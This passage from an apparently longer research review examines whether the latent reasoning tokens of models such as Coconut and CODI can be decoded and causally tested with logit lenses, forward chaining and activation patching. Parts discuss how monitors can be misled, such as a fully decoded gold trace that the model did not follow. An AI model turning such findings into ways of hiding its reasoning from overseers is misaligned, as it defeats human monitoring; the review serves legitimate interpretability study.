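As a baseline, they searched each problem's latent states for five traces from other problems with the same number of steps. They found at least one of the five in only 2 to 8% of cases, even with the allowance, so the top ten tokens do not match just any trace. This is a weaker control for intermediate results than it may seem, because the allowance does little for a trace from another problem. In the gold trace for the pens, 6, 4 and 5 come from the question, so only 24 must appear in the latent states. A borrowed trace such as 7 × 3 = 21, 21 − 2 = 19 would usually need its operands to appear there too. A stricter baseline would combine the question's own numbers wrongly, for instance as 6 + 4 = 10, and count how often 10 appears.

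When the models answered incorrectly, the search still found a gold trace in 24 to 36% of cases. The higher rate for correct answers is the main evidence that these models solve arithmetic problems through the expected steps. Some of the gap arises because the search first requires the correct answer to be in the top ten. It always is when the model answers correctly, but only for 47 to 56% of wrong answers. In the remaining cases, the search would fail regardless of what the latent states contained.

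The success rate also falls as solutions get longer. With the allowance, it drops from 99% on two-step problems to 38% on five-step problems for Coconut on GPT-2, and from 85% to 20% for CODI on the same model. This drop is larger than we would expect just from having more intermediate results to find. If each of the four in a five-step problem were as easy to find as the one in a two-step problem, and independent of the others, the success rates would be about 96% and 52%. Dilgren and Wiegreffe attribute the decline to the models' limited capacity to maintain long traces. But the models solved these problems, so they must have reached the answer by steps that the lens doesn't show, by merging steps, or by a shortcut.

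Coconut does seem to merge steps. In one problem, Bo has 40 crabs, Monic has 36 and Rani has 46, and the gold trace adds 36 and 40 to get 76 before adding 46. Coconut's latent states contain 36 and 46 but not 76, which suggests that it adds all three numbers at the end. In another problem, the model appears to represent 30% as "30", where the gold trace has 30/100. In a third, the intermediate value 21 is missing, but 210 and 2100 appear. The researchers conclude from such cases that their figures are a lower bound on interpretability. This would follow if false hits were negligible, but the random-trace baseline only partly supports that assumption.

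### Building a trace without knowing it

People who monitor a deployed model have no gold trace to look for, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe devised a second method, forward chaining, which proposes steps and then tests them. In their example problem, Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and the total number of medals given out is ten times what the two have together. CODI on Llama-3.2-1B correctly answers 390.

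1. **Candidate steps.** The method takes the highest-ranked integer in a state as the result of a step. In state 2 this is 17. It then tries all ways of producing 17 from two or three available numbers with the four arithmetic operators. The available numbers come from the question, from the results read in earlier states, and from the other high-ranking integers one state back (for Coconut) or two states back (for CODI). Two candidates fit: 22 − 5 and 5 + 22 − 10.
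2. **Altered prompts.** For each candidate, the method changes one relevant number in the question, runs the model again and checks whether the integer in state 2 changes as predicted. It does this three times. With 23 medals instead of 22, both candidates predict 18, and 18 appears. With 6 fewer instead of 5, the first predicts 16 and the second 18, and 16 appears. When 10 becomes 20, the second candidate predicts 7, but the reading stays at 17. In the end 22 − 5 passes all three of its tests and 5 + 22 − 10 passes one.
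3. **Assembly.** Starting from the step that gives the final answer, the method works back through the steps that supply its operands. The result is 22 − 5 = 17, 22 + 17 = 39, 39 × 10 = 390.

The altered prompts improve on backtracking because they test whether a reading changes with the quantity it is supposed to represent. A number that ranked high by accident would seldom pass all three tests. The reliability of a verified trace depends on how many tests each step must pass. The wrong candidate above passed one test, so a trace that needs only one pass per step may contain false steps. But requiring all three passes rejects a correct step if the model miscalculates one altered problem. The medals trace fails this requirement because its last step passed only two tests.

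The method works only on problems in which all numbers are distinct and each is a single token, and 460 of the 1,319 test problems qualified. For Coconut on GPT-2, it found and verified a trace for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one test, 84% with two tests and 67% with all three. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for incorrect answers. The 67% figure is the safest of the three because a false step can easily pass a single test.

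For CODI, results differed by at most eight percentage points between base models. For Coconut, they were up to 49 points lower with the larger Llama than with GPT-2. Size may not be the reason, because the training also differed. The Llama model had one latent token per replaced step instead of two and trained for 10 epochs instead of 50. Its accuracy was 35.7%, below the 45.3% that Shen and colleagues had reported for the same combination and only about six points above a Llama model that answers directly, so it may have made little use of its latent tokens. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suspect that training on gold traces makes these models readable. Even if they are right, such training is not sufficient by itself, because the Llama Coconut model was trained on the same traces as the others.

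The medals example also contains a reading that doesn't fit the assembled trace. The top integer in state 1 is 39, the sum of the two children's medals, but the 17 needed to compute it doesn't become the top integer until state 2. When Ali has 23 medals, state 1 shows 41, the correct new sum, so the 39 was not a coincidence. Forward chaining discards it because no combination of the numbers available at that point gives 39. The model may have computed 17 in its middle layers before the first latent token, or found the sum in another way, such as 2 × 22 − 5. In either case, the numbers became readable in a different order from the steps in the verified trace.

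Several requirements limit where researchers can use forward chaining. The set of possible operations must be small and known, and every step must depend on a number or word in the prompt that researchers can change with a predictable result. A question that links two facts doesn't meet the second requirement when the intermediate step comes entirely from the model's own knowledge. Logic problems are difficult because many steps have the same result, "true" or "false". The model must also perform the same step at the same latent token in the original and altered prompts. A fixed budget of six latent tokens and uniform training traces may encourage this consistency, but nothing comparable encourages it in a model that learned latent reasoning from ordinary text.

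### Steps that disappear in longer chains

School arithmetic has the disadvantage that a problem can have many valid solutions, so a missing number is hard to interpret. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, used a task in which each value depends on the one before it. The model receives a list of numbers x₁, x₂, … and must compute

s₁ = x₁, sₜ = sₜ₋₁ · xₜ + 1 (mod 50)

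where "mod 50" means keeping the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 6, 9 and 4, the intermediate state s₂ is 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which leaves 5, and the answer s₃ is 5 × 4 + 1 = 21. This is a two-hop problem. They trained a small three-layer transformer on the task by CODI's method, with the full list of states as the written trace and six latent tokens.

On two-hop problems, the logit lens gave the correct s₂ an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71 at each of the six latent tokens, compared with 0.02 for a random guess among 50 values. On three-hop problems, both intermediate states were readable in most training runs. From four hops on, only the last intermediate state, or sometimes the last two, remained readable, even at 31 hops. Giving the model up to 20 latent tokens didn't make the earlier states readable. Linear probes did not reveal a full chain either, so the model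 probably wasn't storing the missing states in directions that its output matrix can't decode.

Liang and Pan attribute the disappearance to how much of the past the answer depends on. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 can give only 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40, and ten different values of the previous state lead to each of these. After such a step, most of the detail in the earlier states no longer affects the answer. With a modulus of 50, 29 of the 49 possible multipliers merge states in this way, so a model can often predict the answer from a rough summary of the past and the last few inputs. With a prime modulus such as 41, no multiplier merges states, and the answer depends on the whole history. For modulus 41, even the last intermediate state disappeared from the readings, and accuracy over all chain lengths was 9%, compared with 44% for modulus 50. A model that wrote out its steps scored 100% on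 both.

A reading could therefore plausibly be empty because the model doesn't compute the step, rather than because the lens fails. But the model got many of the longer problems wrong, and the logit-lens averages include those failures. The explanation also doesn't apply to GSM8k-Aug, where longer traces were harder to find too. Ordinary addition, or multiplication by a number other than zero, never turns two different intermediate values into the same one, so every earlier result affects the answer.

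They also removed parts of the training loss. The last intermediate state remained readable without the loss that aligns student and teacher, but was no longer reliably readable when they also removed the teacher's loss on the written trace. In this small model, learning to write the steps made latent steps readable with the lens, even though the student never had to write them.

An ordinary three-layer transformer, trained without written steps or latent tokens, also learned to compute every intermediate state, and the lens could read each one at the position of the next input. A five-layer version showed little or no sign of this. The three-layer model may still have had some supervision of intermediate values, though not from written steps. CODI's training included shorter sequences, whose answers are the intermediate states of longer ones, and the ordinary transformer may have trained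 on the same mixture.

### Alternating storage and computation

In *Scratchpad Thinking*, Goyal, Peters and colleagues (2025) propose a more detailed account of CODI's latent tokens, in which even-numbered steps store numbers and odd-numbered steps perform operations on them. They combined attention analysis and patching with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states down into a large set of features, few of which are active at once. Interfering with number features damaged performance most at the storage steps, and when the researchers forced the model to answer early, accuracy jumped after the computation steps.

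Dilgren and Wiegreffe's readings show a similar alternation for CODI on GPT-2, the model for which they describe this claim. In the problem with the trace 60, 15, 75, the lens shows 60 in state 0 and 15 in states 2, 4 and 6. They did not find the alternation in Coconut. In CODI on Llama-3.2-1B, some latent tokens also have results and others don't, but the two kinds don't alternate regularly. In the medals problem, for instance, the sum and the difference appear in states 1 and 2 and again in states 4 and 5.

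An experiment with tuned lenses gives the alternation more support in the larger model. *Latent Reasoning Sprint #2*, a LessWrong post, reports that a tuned lens detected the final answer most often at latent tokens 2 and 4 of a public CODI checkpoint for Llama-3.2-1B. The peaks were at the same tokens whether the author counted only the top token or any of the top ten. A linear probe that separates intermediate results from final answers responded most strongly at tokens 3 and 5. The tuned lens also returned the word "Therefore" after token 3, and more often towards token 6, which suggests that the states resemble positions in a written solution.

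These findings all indicate that latent tokens at different positions contain different things, but they are weaker evidence that the odd-numbered tokens perform computation. In earlier readings, those tokens stood out for their high entropy, which could mean that a calculation is in progress or that the hidden state has no close counterpart in the vocabulary. A tuned lens trained on CODI's latent tokens failed on hidden states from outside latent reasoning, so researchers can't validate it on ordinary text and then trust it on latent tokens.

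*neverix's shortform* points out that the scratchpad analysis averaged attention over all heads and layers, which can hide differences between them. The post also argues that the match between operands and the most-attended tokens must be specific to simple arithmetic, where the operands appear in the question as separate tokens.

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the scratchpad pattern comes from latent reasoning. They trained several versions of GPT-2 on GSM8k and measured how often a latent token decoded to an intermediate result from the gold trace. The most informative control followed Coconut's curriculum but replaced the latent tokens with learned placeholder tokens. These are the same for every problem, so the model can't feed its last hidden state back in as input. It can still compute at the placeholder positions, because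 its layers run there too.

The placeholder model had a higher overall hit rate than CODI, although it solved only 26% of the problems and CODI solved 42%. The alternation between steps also appeared, with different strengths and at different positions, in Coconut and in a GPT-2 that had learned only to write its steps, so it can't be specific to CODI's training method. Aswal and colleagues also checked whether the first latent token matches the first gold step, the second token the second step, and so on. This agreement fell sharply with depth in every model, which contradicts the idea that the model fills in a scratchpad step by step.

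All the models with the pattern had learned from gold traces. Base GPT-2, which had not trained on any traces, had a hit rate near zero, but it also solved only 1.4% of the problems, so it probably had few correct intermediate results to decode. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the traces create the pattern, or what the lens would find in a capable model that had learned without them.

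### Readable steps that the model does not follow

One wrong answer in the backtracking experiment shows how finding the correct trace can mislead a monitor. Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and then has $100, and the question asks how much she had at the start. The gold trace is 5 × 8 = 40, 100 − 40 = 60. Coconut on GPT-2 answered 140, apparently because it added the 40. The search still found the complete gold trace, with 40 ranked first in state 1 and 60 ranked sixth at the answer position. A monitor who saw this result but not the model's answer could not tell that the model had taken a different last step.

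A readable value may also have no effect on the answer even when the model answers correctly. In Liang and Pan's two-hop task, the lens could read s₂ at all six latent tokens. But patching correct states into a run with a corrupted input restored the answer only at the start marker and the early latent tokens. Decoding alone would not have shown this difference between the early and later tokens.

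The altered prompts in forward chaining don't show whether the model uses a decoded state to produce its answer. Changing 22 medals to 23 changes every state that depends on that number, including any the model doesn't use. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore call their evidence correlational and don't claim that the models use the recovered traces.

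## Removal and patching tests of the decoded steps

The decoding studies do not show whether the models use the steps that researchers read from their latent tokens. In the problem about the pens, a latent token may contain 24 even though the model works out both steps at the positions of the question's words. To test this, researchers remove or replace the latent tokens and check whether the answer changes.

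If the model gives the same answer without its latent tokens, it didn't need them for that problem. A changed answer is harder to interpret, because a damaged input can disrupt later computation even if the decoded number was irrelevant. Activation patching avoids this problem if researchers count a change only when the new answer is the one the inserted value implies. Most tests of latent tokens are less strict, but *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) applies this criterion to written reasoning. Each of its interventions has a known target answer, so it can count how often the answer changes to that target instead of measuring only lost accuracy.

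### Ending latent reasoning early

Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut latent reasoning short by inserting its end marker after zero to five of the six latent tokens, and compared each answer with the one the model gives after all six. They recorded when the answer stopped changing. On PrOntoQA and ProsQA, this happened after 4% of the latent tokens or less on average, so the models nearly always gave their final answer without using any. Models that write out their reasoning needed 47 to 98% of their steps on the same datasets.

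On the arithmetic dataset GSM8k-Aug, by contrast, the answer settled after 69% of the latent tokens for Coconut on GPT-2, or about four of the six. The figure was 54% for CODI on GPT-2, 38% for CODI on Llama-3.2-1B and 23% for Coconut on Llama. The models that write their steps needed over 90%.

A latent token could still make an answer more probable without changing it, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tracked the probability of the final answer. On the two logic datasets, it stayed near 1 on average regardless of the number of latent tokens. These results contradict Hao and colleagues' proposal that Coconut solves ProsQA by exploring several paths in parallel. Hao and colleagues had observed that the first latent token spreads probability across several categories and the second concentrates it on one, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that the leading category is already the model's final answer.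 They allow that a model might search while it reads the question, and models trained from scratch may behave differently.

The logic datasets also have weaknesses that could make latent reasoning unnecessary. In one PrOntoQA problem, Max is both a "vumpus" and a "lorpus", and the question is whether he is wooden. The vumpus statements lead to two further facts and the lorpus statements to only one. In every PrOntoQA problem, the branch with more continuations leads to the correct conclusion, and a model could find that branch by counting how often the question mentions each category. Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out this shortcut but don't show that their models take it.

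*Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2026) provides more direct evidence for ProsQA. The study changed a single statement in each of 405 problems so that the other of the two offered answers became correct. Among the problems each model had originally solved, a GPT-2 that writes its steps switched to the new correct answer in 72.5%, Coconut in 16.6% and CODI in 3.8%. Coconut and CODI mostly kept their old answer when the path to it no longer existed, so they can't have been following that path reliably. We would learn little about how they reach their answers by decoding their latent tokens.

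On arithmetic, Dilgren and Wiegreffe confirmed that the latent tokens contain information about the specific problem. They replaced each token with the average of the latent tokens at the same position across the validation problems. This keeps what the problems have in common and removes what distinguishes them. Accuracy on the logic datasets changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. On GSM8k-Aug, it fell by 26.0 points for Coconut on GPT-2, 31.5 for CODI on GPT-2 and 25.0 for CODI on Llama, but only 5.8 for Coconut on Llama. That small loss may explain why forward chaining verified fewer of the traces from Coconut on Llama.

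Removing the information in the latent tokens of a GPT-2 trained with Coconut cut its accuracy from 33.1% to about 7%, well below the 16.8% of a GPT-2 trained to answer directly, without latent tokens. So a removal test measures how much a finished model depends on its latent tokens, which can be far more than it gained by having them.

### One network that answers in three ways

Shen and colleagues measured the gain by comparing CODI with a separate model trained only on questions and answers. On Llama-3.2-1B, CODI scored 24.7 points higher. But CODI is also trained to write gold traces, which the direct-answer model is not trained on. This training might have improved the shared weights enough to account for the difference, even if the latent tokens contributed nothing at inference.

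Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) devised a fairer baseline, which Dilgren and Wiegreffe later adopted. They train a single network to answer in three modes and use markers to select one:

1. In direct mode, the end-of-reasoning marker follows the question immediately and the network gives its answer.
2. In written mode, a start marker follows the question, and the network writes its steps before answering.
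3. In latent mode, the network runs through six latent tokens between the two markers.

All three modes share the same weights and have benefited from the same traces, so any difference between the direct and latent modes must come from what happens after the question or from how well the network learned each mode.

Cywiński and colleagues trained such a network with CODI on Llama-3.2-1B, for ten epochs on about 40 million tokens from GSM8k and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset of everyday knowledge. On GSM8k it scored 36.72% in direct mode, 42.10% in written mode and 41.60% in latent mode. The latent tokens added 4.88 points over direct mode, about a fifth of the gain that Shen and colleagues reported. They also added 15.55 points on MultiArith and 2.73 on SVAMP, both sets of arithmetic word problems, but nothing on CommonsenseQA.

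In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's replication of the same combination, latent mode instead scored 2.4 points below direct mode. The table shows the percent accuracy of all five networks on grade-school arithmetic.

| Network trained by | Latent method and base model | Direct | Written | Latent | Latent minus direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cywiński and colleagues | CODI, Llama-3.2-1B | 36.7 | 42.1 | 41.6 | +4.9 |
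| Dilgren and Wiegreffe | CODI, Llama-3.2-1B | 36.1 | 53.6 | 33.7 | −2.4 |
| Dilgren and Wiegreffe | CODI, GPT-2 | 27.8 | 37.2 | 33.7 | +5.9 |
| Dilgren and Wiegreffe | Coconut, Llama-3.2-1B | 29.2 | 59.4 | 30.1 | +0.9 |
| Dilgren and Wiegreffe | Coconut, GPT-2 | 22.4 | 41.3 | 22.1 | −0.3 |

The two CODI networks on Llama have almost the same accuracy in direct mode. Their results differ because one learned latent mode better and the other learned written mode better. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained a separate network for each dataset, so the training data differed. A loss of 2.4 points is also only about 32 of the 1,319 test problems. Neither result establishes the general size, or even the sign, of the benefit of latent tokens, but both are far below 24.7 points.

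Training on traces does not necessarily explain the rest. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's ordinary CODI model on Llama, which did not have to learn a direct mode, scored 56.0% with latent tokens, compared with 33.7% for the three-mode network's latent mode. The other three combinations also lost 5.6 to 11 points. Learning three modes at once seems to weaken latent reasoning, so the fairer baseline is compared with a weaker latent reasoner. The three-mode network's direct mode scored about 20 points below the ordinary CODI model, and a benefit from latent tokens could account for part of that gap.

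The comparison is much clearer on ProsQA. When trained separately, a direct-answer GPT-2 scored 76.0% and Coconut scored 98.0%. In the three-mode network, the direct-answer and latent modes both scored 94.2%, so most of the 22-point gap could be closed without any latent tokens, as expected from the early-stopping test.

### Replacing the intermediate values

Cywiński and colleagues then tested whether the values that the logit lens finds in CODI's latent vectors affect its answers. They wrote 20 templates for three-step word problems and filled them with numbers from 1 to 10, which gave 1,000 prompts for most experiments. In one problem, a team of 3 people recruits 5 more, and then every member recruits 2 additional people. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16, and 8 + 16 = 24.

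The logit lens showed 8 at the third latent vector and 16 at the fifth. Across all prompts, the two intermediate values were highly probable at these positions, even when the model answered incorrectly. Most other readings had low probabilities and were hard to interpret. The final answer, 24, did not appear, which the researchers attribute to training traces that omit the last step. Accuracy rose markedly after the fifth latent step and peaked there, although the model had always trained with six.

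For the first patching experiment, they used ten combinations of numbers in the 20 templates. They overwrote one latent vector at a time with one of three substitutes:

- the average vector from other prompts with the same intermediate values,
- the average vector from prompts with different intermediate values, or
- a random vector.

Replacing the vector at the third or fifth position with an average from prompts with different values clearly lowered accuracy, while an average from prompts with the same values left it unchanged. In the team problem, a vector from another story whose first step gives 8 could replace the original. At the remaining positions, neither kind of average changed accuracy. Even random vectors did not lower accuracy at the last two positions, so the model apparently no longer used its latent vectors after processing the second value.

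This patching test gives better evidence than a removal test because the harmless and harmful substitutes are both averages of real latent vectors and differ mainly in the values they represent. However, there were only ten combinations of numbers, so many of the prompts that shared the intermediate value 8 probably also shared the operands 3 and 5. The substitute might then have preserved the operands, leaving the model to add them again. Only the two positions where the lens showed results were sensitive to substitution, which counts against this explanation. Substitutes from problems that reach 8 as 2 + 6 would settle whether the model was adding the operands again.

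The next experiment tested whether patching could lead the model to a specific predicted answer. The researchers computed average vectors for particular values of the second step and inserted them at the fifth position. For example, if the inserted vector stands for 20 instead of 16 and the model uses this value in the last step, it should answer 8 + 20 = 28. Without patching, the model almost never gave the answer implied by the inserted value. With patching, it did so much more often, and far more often than with a random vector. This held whether the vectors came from the same template or different ones, and when the researchers also replaced the hidden states at every layer of that position.

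The model still didn't switch to the predicted answer very often. Cywiński and colleagues attribute this to the question, which is unchanged and still has the answer 24. They had also found signs of the intermediate results and the final answer in the hidden states at the question's tokens, so the model had already done part of the calculation before the first latent token. The latent vectors are therefore one of at least two routes to the answer.

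One test measured how much the latent route can do alone by removing the specific numbers from the question. It averaged the hidden states across 50 versions of each template, each with different numbers. For example, an averaged prompt still describes a team that recruits new members, but no longer indicates how many. The model almost never answered correctly from the averaged prompts. Putting the original latent vectors back raised accuracy to about 20%, against a baseline of 55%. Vectors averaged over other prompts with the same intermediate values did equally well, while vectors from prompts with different values recovered no accuracy.

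The equal result for the first two conditions suggests that the latent vectors mostly contribute the intermediate values. The 20% is harder to interpret because the experiment doesn't separate two possible explanations. In the team problem, the last step needs only 8 and 16, so the latent vectors could be enough. But if the last step of another template also needs a number from the question, as in 24 − 5 for the pens, the model would fail even if it used its latent vectors perfectly. Alternatively, the model may recover only part of its accuracy from the latent vectors because it normally draws on the question for the rest.

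So this small CODI model does use the decoded values on these templates. The evidence is good because the researchers knew in advance which values to expect and could find the position that held each one. They could also average over many prompts, because every template had two intermediate results and the model always stored them in the same places. They couldn't do either with problems that have an unknown number of steps or steps that aren't numbers.

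Cywiński and colleagues chose CODI partly because they considered the natural-language prior in its latent vectors relatively weak. But they suspect that learning to write out steps at the same time encourages the model to reason similarly in latent mode. If so, a model trained only by reinforcement learning, with no written steps to learn from, might develop representations that the logit lens can't decode.

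### Larger models and other tasks

Other studies have intervened on latent tokens in more models, but mostly with less specific predictions. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* reports setting single latent tokens to zero in Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-4B. This changed 10 to 20% of answers or more on GSM8K for several of the models, but mostly fewer than 10% on CommonsenseQA. The effect varied across the six positions and was often strongest in the middle. Answers changed less with stronger base models. A low rate of changed answers for one position doesn't show that its content is unused, because another latent token may hold the same value, as in the medals problem.

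Zero is also an unusual input for a network that has never received it. Jin and colleagues compared three ways of replacing all of CODI's latent tokens at once, using a Llama model trained on ProsQA. Average vectors changed 0.39% of answers, random noise of matching size changed 1.40%, and zeros changed 36.91%. Testing only zeros could therefore make the model appear to depend heavily on latent reasoning for ProsQA, so the contrast between GSM8K and CommonsenseQA in the single-token tests is more informative than the rates themselves.

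The answer format also affects the results of these tests. Jin and colleagues trained two Coconut models on the same GSM8K problems. One had to produce the number, and the other chose between the correct number and a wrong one. When they replaced all the latent tokens with noise, the first model became more sensitive to the change during training, and the second became less sensitive. Swapping latent tokens between questions gave the same contrast. Having two options may let a model find a shortcut, even on problems where it would otherwise have to calculate.

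This helps explain a negative result from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) swapped Coconut's latent tokens between questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. Llama 3 8B's accuracy was 60.9% before the swap and 61.0% after, although 17.9% of its answers changed. When they swapped written reasoning instead, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 43.4%. They conclude that latent tokens are placeholders with little influence on the answer. But they had trained these models on PrOntoQA, where latent tokens are unnecessary, and tested them on MMLU, whose questions are multiple-choice and depend largely on knowledge. The result is convincing for that setting but is weak evidence about arithmetic.

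Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, are much more favourable. They studied Coconut and CODI on models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and argue that latent tokens are faithful, compressed versions of written steps and that the early ones influence the answer most. To test the first claim, they trained a linear map from latent tokens to the hidden states at the ends of written steps. The map raised the cosine similarity between the two by 0.61 over no mapping, which shows that latent tokens correspond to written steps but not that the model uses the matching content to reach its answer.

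Their causal tests are weaker than this summary suggests. Removing all the latent tokens changed only 10.7% of answers, and removing all but the first changed 8.7%. Nudging an early latent token in the direction that makes the correct answer more likely changed 24.1% of answers, but the researchers used the correct answer to compute that direction. This test shows that the output responds to changes at that position, which would be true even if the original latent token had contained nothing useful.

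They also moved the entire latent sequence from one problem into another and describe the result as transferring the reasoning plan. This changed only 2.5% of answers, whereas moving written reasoning changed 95.0%. Their claim depends on a second score, which measures whether the output shifts towards the other problem's answer. It was 48.3% for latent tokens and 30.0% for written steps. If this score is the share of cases that shift in the right direction, 48.3% is about what random shifts would produce.

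The geometric probe has a similar problem. Chang and colleagues trained a small network to assign each state an "energy" that falls at every step from the end of the question to the start of the answer. The energy fell throughout in 99.0% of chains, and they took this as evidence of an orderly descent towards the solution. But the network was trained to produce that fall, and it could do so by detecting how far along the sequence a state is, whether or not the model is reasoning.

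As a practical check, Chang and colleagues used their probes to adjust latent tokens during inference, which raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points in every combination of model and task. They report tuning the strength of each adjustment on separate validation problems. But the accuracies they list for Coconut on Qwen3-8B at the tuned settings are identical to its test results, so they may have tuned on the test problems, which could explain gains this small.

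The low transplant rate doesn't prove that latent tokens are unused in larger models, because the models could still recompute the answer from the original question. Cywiński and colleagues controlled for this by averaging out the numbers in the question before restoring the latent vectors. Chang and colleagues didn't include this control, nor did they replace one decoded intermediate value with another to see whether the answer changed accordingly.

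## Comparisons of training methods, and whether gold traces inflate the results

The best causal evidence for decoded steps comes from a small CODI model trained on written solutions to similar problems. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that such training may explain why they could interpret Coconut and CODI so well. They suggest that vocabulary projection may fail on models with a weaker natural-language prior (a weaker tendency for hidden states to resemble word representations), such as models that learned latent reasoning during pretraining.

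Cywiński and colleagues, by contrast, considered CODI's prior relatively weak. Both groups can be right, because they compare CODI with different things. CODI doesn't train any latent token to match a word or a written step, so its prior is probably weaker than that of a method that does. But the same weights also learn to write out the traces, which probably makes the prior stronger than in a model trained without traces. Neither group measured the prior's strength. Cywiński and colleagues' own caution was about models trained by reinforcement learning alone, without written reasoning to learn from.

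In Liang and Pan's small models, readings of CODI became unreliable when it was trained without its trace and alignment losses. But an ordinary three-layer transformer trained without written steps was still readable, so traces aren't always necessary for a readable result.

### What "inflate" could mean

Training on gold traces could make the model itself reason in word-like steps. A reading of 24 in the problem about the pens would then be correct, and the model would use that value, but we could infer little from this about models that learned differently. To test this, researchers would train the same architecture with and without traces until both versions solve the same problems, then apply the logit lens and a linear probe to each. If they could read 24 from both models with the probe but from only one with the lens, the lens's success would depend on the training method. They would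 also have to confirm by patching that both models use the value.

Training on gold traces may also leave readable steps that the model doesn't use. Coconut's curriculum trains latent tokens to help predict the next written equation. Later stages delete that equation, but nothing forces the model to stop storing the information it learned to store, even if it has since found a faster way to reach the answer. If this happens, researchers should be able to replace some readable steps without changing the answer. To attribute this to the traces, they would also have to show that it happens less often in models trained without them.

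The score could also favour models trained on traces. The gold trace for the pens goes through 24, but a model could start at −5 and add 6 four times, which goes through 1, 7 and 13 before reaching 19. A search for the gold trace would count that model as unreadable even if the lens showed all three numbers. A model trained on gold traces would probably avoid such routes, so it would score well partly because its training and the search use the same solution. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on different valid solutions and scoring each copy against both sets. They could also use a search that doesn't need a known trace.

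Dilgren and Wiegreffe did the latter with forward chaining, which verified a trace for most of the correct answers from Coconut on GPT-2. It could recover the route through 1, 7 and 13, because each step combines two available numbers. Scoring against the taught trace therefore can't account for most of the success with that model. However, forward chaining still searches for steps that combine a few numbers with the four basic operators, as the training equations do. It would also miss the reasoning of a model that worked with approximate sizes or remainders.

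Comparisons of training methods can provide more evidence about the other two possibilities. The methods range from giving every latent token a written step as its target to reinforcement learning without any traces.

### Training latent tokens to be decodable

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, tie latent tokens more closely to written steps than Coconut or CODI does. Their method can be added to either one. During training, a second language model, the decoder, receives a single latent token zₖ, without the question or the other latent tokens, and must write step k of the gold trace, sₖ. The total loss combines this task with the usual loss on the answer:

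L = − λ_step Σ log p_decoder(sₖ | zₖ) + λ_answer L_answer

In the pens example, the decoder would have to write "6 × 4 = 24" from the first latent token and "24 − 5 = 19" from the second. The gradient flows back through each latent token into the main model, so the model learns to encode each step in the matching token. At inference the model runs without the decoder, but researchers can reattach the decoder to translate the latent tokens into text.

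Such translations need careful interpretation because the training directly minimises translation errors, so a high rate of correct steps would mainly show that the training had worked. The decoder also has the same architecture as the main model, so it can do arithmetic itself. It could write "24" even if the latent token contained only 6, 4 and a multiplication sign. Researchers would have to edit the latent token until the decoder writes "6 × 5 = 30", then check whether the answer changes to 25, to find out whether the main model uses the step.

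Wei and colleagues developed the method because Coconut's training can collapse. As they increased the number of latent steps from one to four, accuracy on GSM8k-Aug generally rose, but with five it fell to 12.5%, below the 19.1% that a GPT-2 trained to answer directly reached in the same study. The collapsed model's latent vectors had become nearly identical and moved away from the centre of the word embeddings. When projected onto the vocabulary, they showed mostly numbers and hardly any operators.

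The collapsed model was also trained on gold traces, so traces don't guarantee that latent tokens stay close to words. But the model had lost most of its ability, so its latent tokens may have contained little to find. Dilgren and Wiegreffe rarely found operators even in models that work, so the missing operators are not a reliable sign of failure.

The decoder loss often improves accuracy. On GSM8k-Aug, it raised accuracy from 36.6% to 44.8% for Coconut on GPT-2 and from 52.7% to 56.1% for CODI on Llama-3.2-1B. If latent tokens were easier to read after such a gain, the reason could be that the model now computes more steps correctly. This is less of a concern for CODI on GPT-2, where accuracy barely changed (from 42.0% to 42.6%). Wei and colleagues illustrate their decoder with worked examples and measure the distances between latent tokens. Comparing how often the ordinary logit lens finds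 the gold steps in CODI on GPT-2 with and without the decoder loss would be a more informative test of whether gold traces inflate the results.

### Weak and strong supervision

Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, tested whether stronger supervision makes a model rely more on its latent tokens. They class Coconut and CODI as weakly supervised, and SIM-CoT (added to CODI) and CoLaR as strongly supervised. In this study, CoLaR averages the representations of every five consecutive tokens in the written trace and trains the model to produce these averages as its latent tokens.

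After the latent phase, they added random noise to the latent embedding before the model wrote its answer. The noise had a standard deviation of 100 in every dimension, which for GPT-2 gives it a typical length of about 2,800, compared with an average of 24 for the latent embeddings. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after adding the noise.

| Method | Supervision | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, ProsQA | GPT-2, GSM8K | GPT-2, ProsQA |
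|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | Weak | 37.0 → 20.6 | 99.4 → 99.4 | 34.1 → 3.8 | 97.8 → 89.0 |
| CODI | Weak | 55.6 → 27.5 | 100.0 → 99.6 | 43.6 → 8.9 | 80.8 → 80.8 |
| SIM-CoT | Strong | 56.0 → 10.1 | 100.0 → 97.6 | 42.2 → 7.1 | 80.6 → 75.6 |
| CoLaR | Strong | 25.2 → 3.3 | 98.2 → 60.9 | 18.4 → 2.8 | 77.5 → 46.8 |
| Written steps | – | 61.7 → 0.0 | 90.6 → 0.4 | 43.6 → 0.1 | 81.0 → 0.0 |

CODI and SIM-CoT on Llama are the most informative pair. They produce latent tokens in the same way and solve almost the same share of GSM8K problems, but the noise lowers SIM-CoT's accuracy by 46 percentage points and CODI's by only 28. Step supervision therefore seems to make Llama depend more on its latent tokens, but on GPT-2 both methods lose about 35 points. Cui and colleagues also list twice as many training epochs for SIM-CoT as for CODI, although they used published checkpoints for GSM8K where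 these existed.

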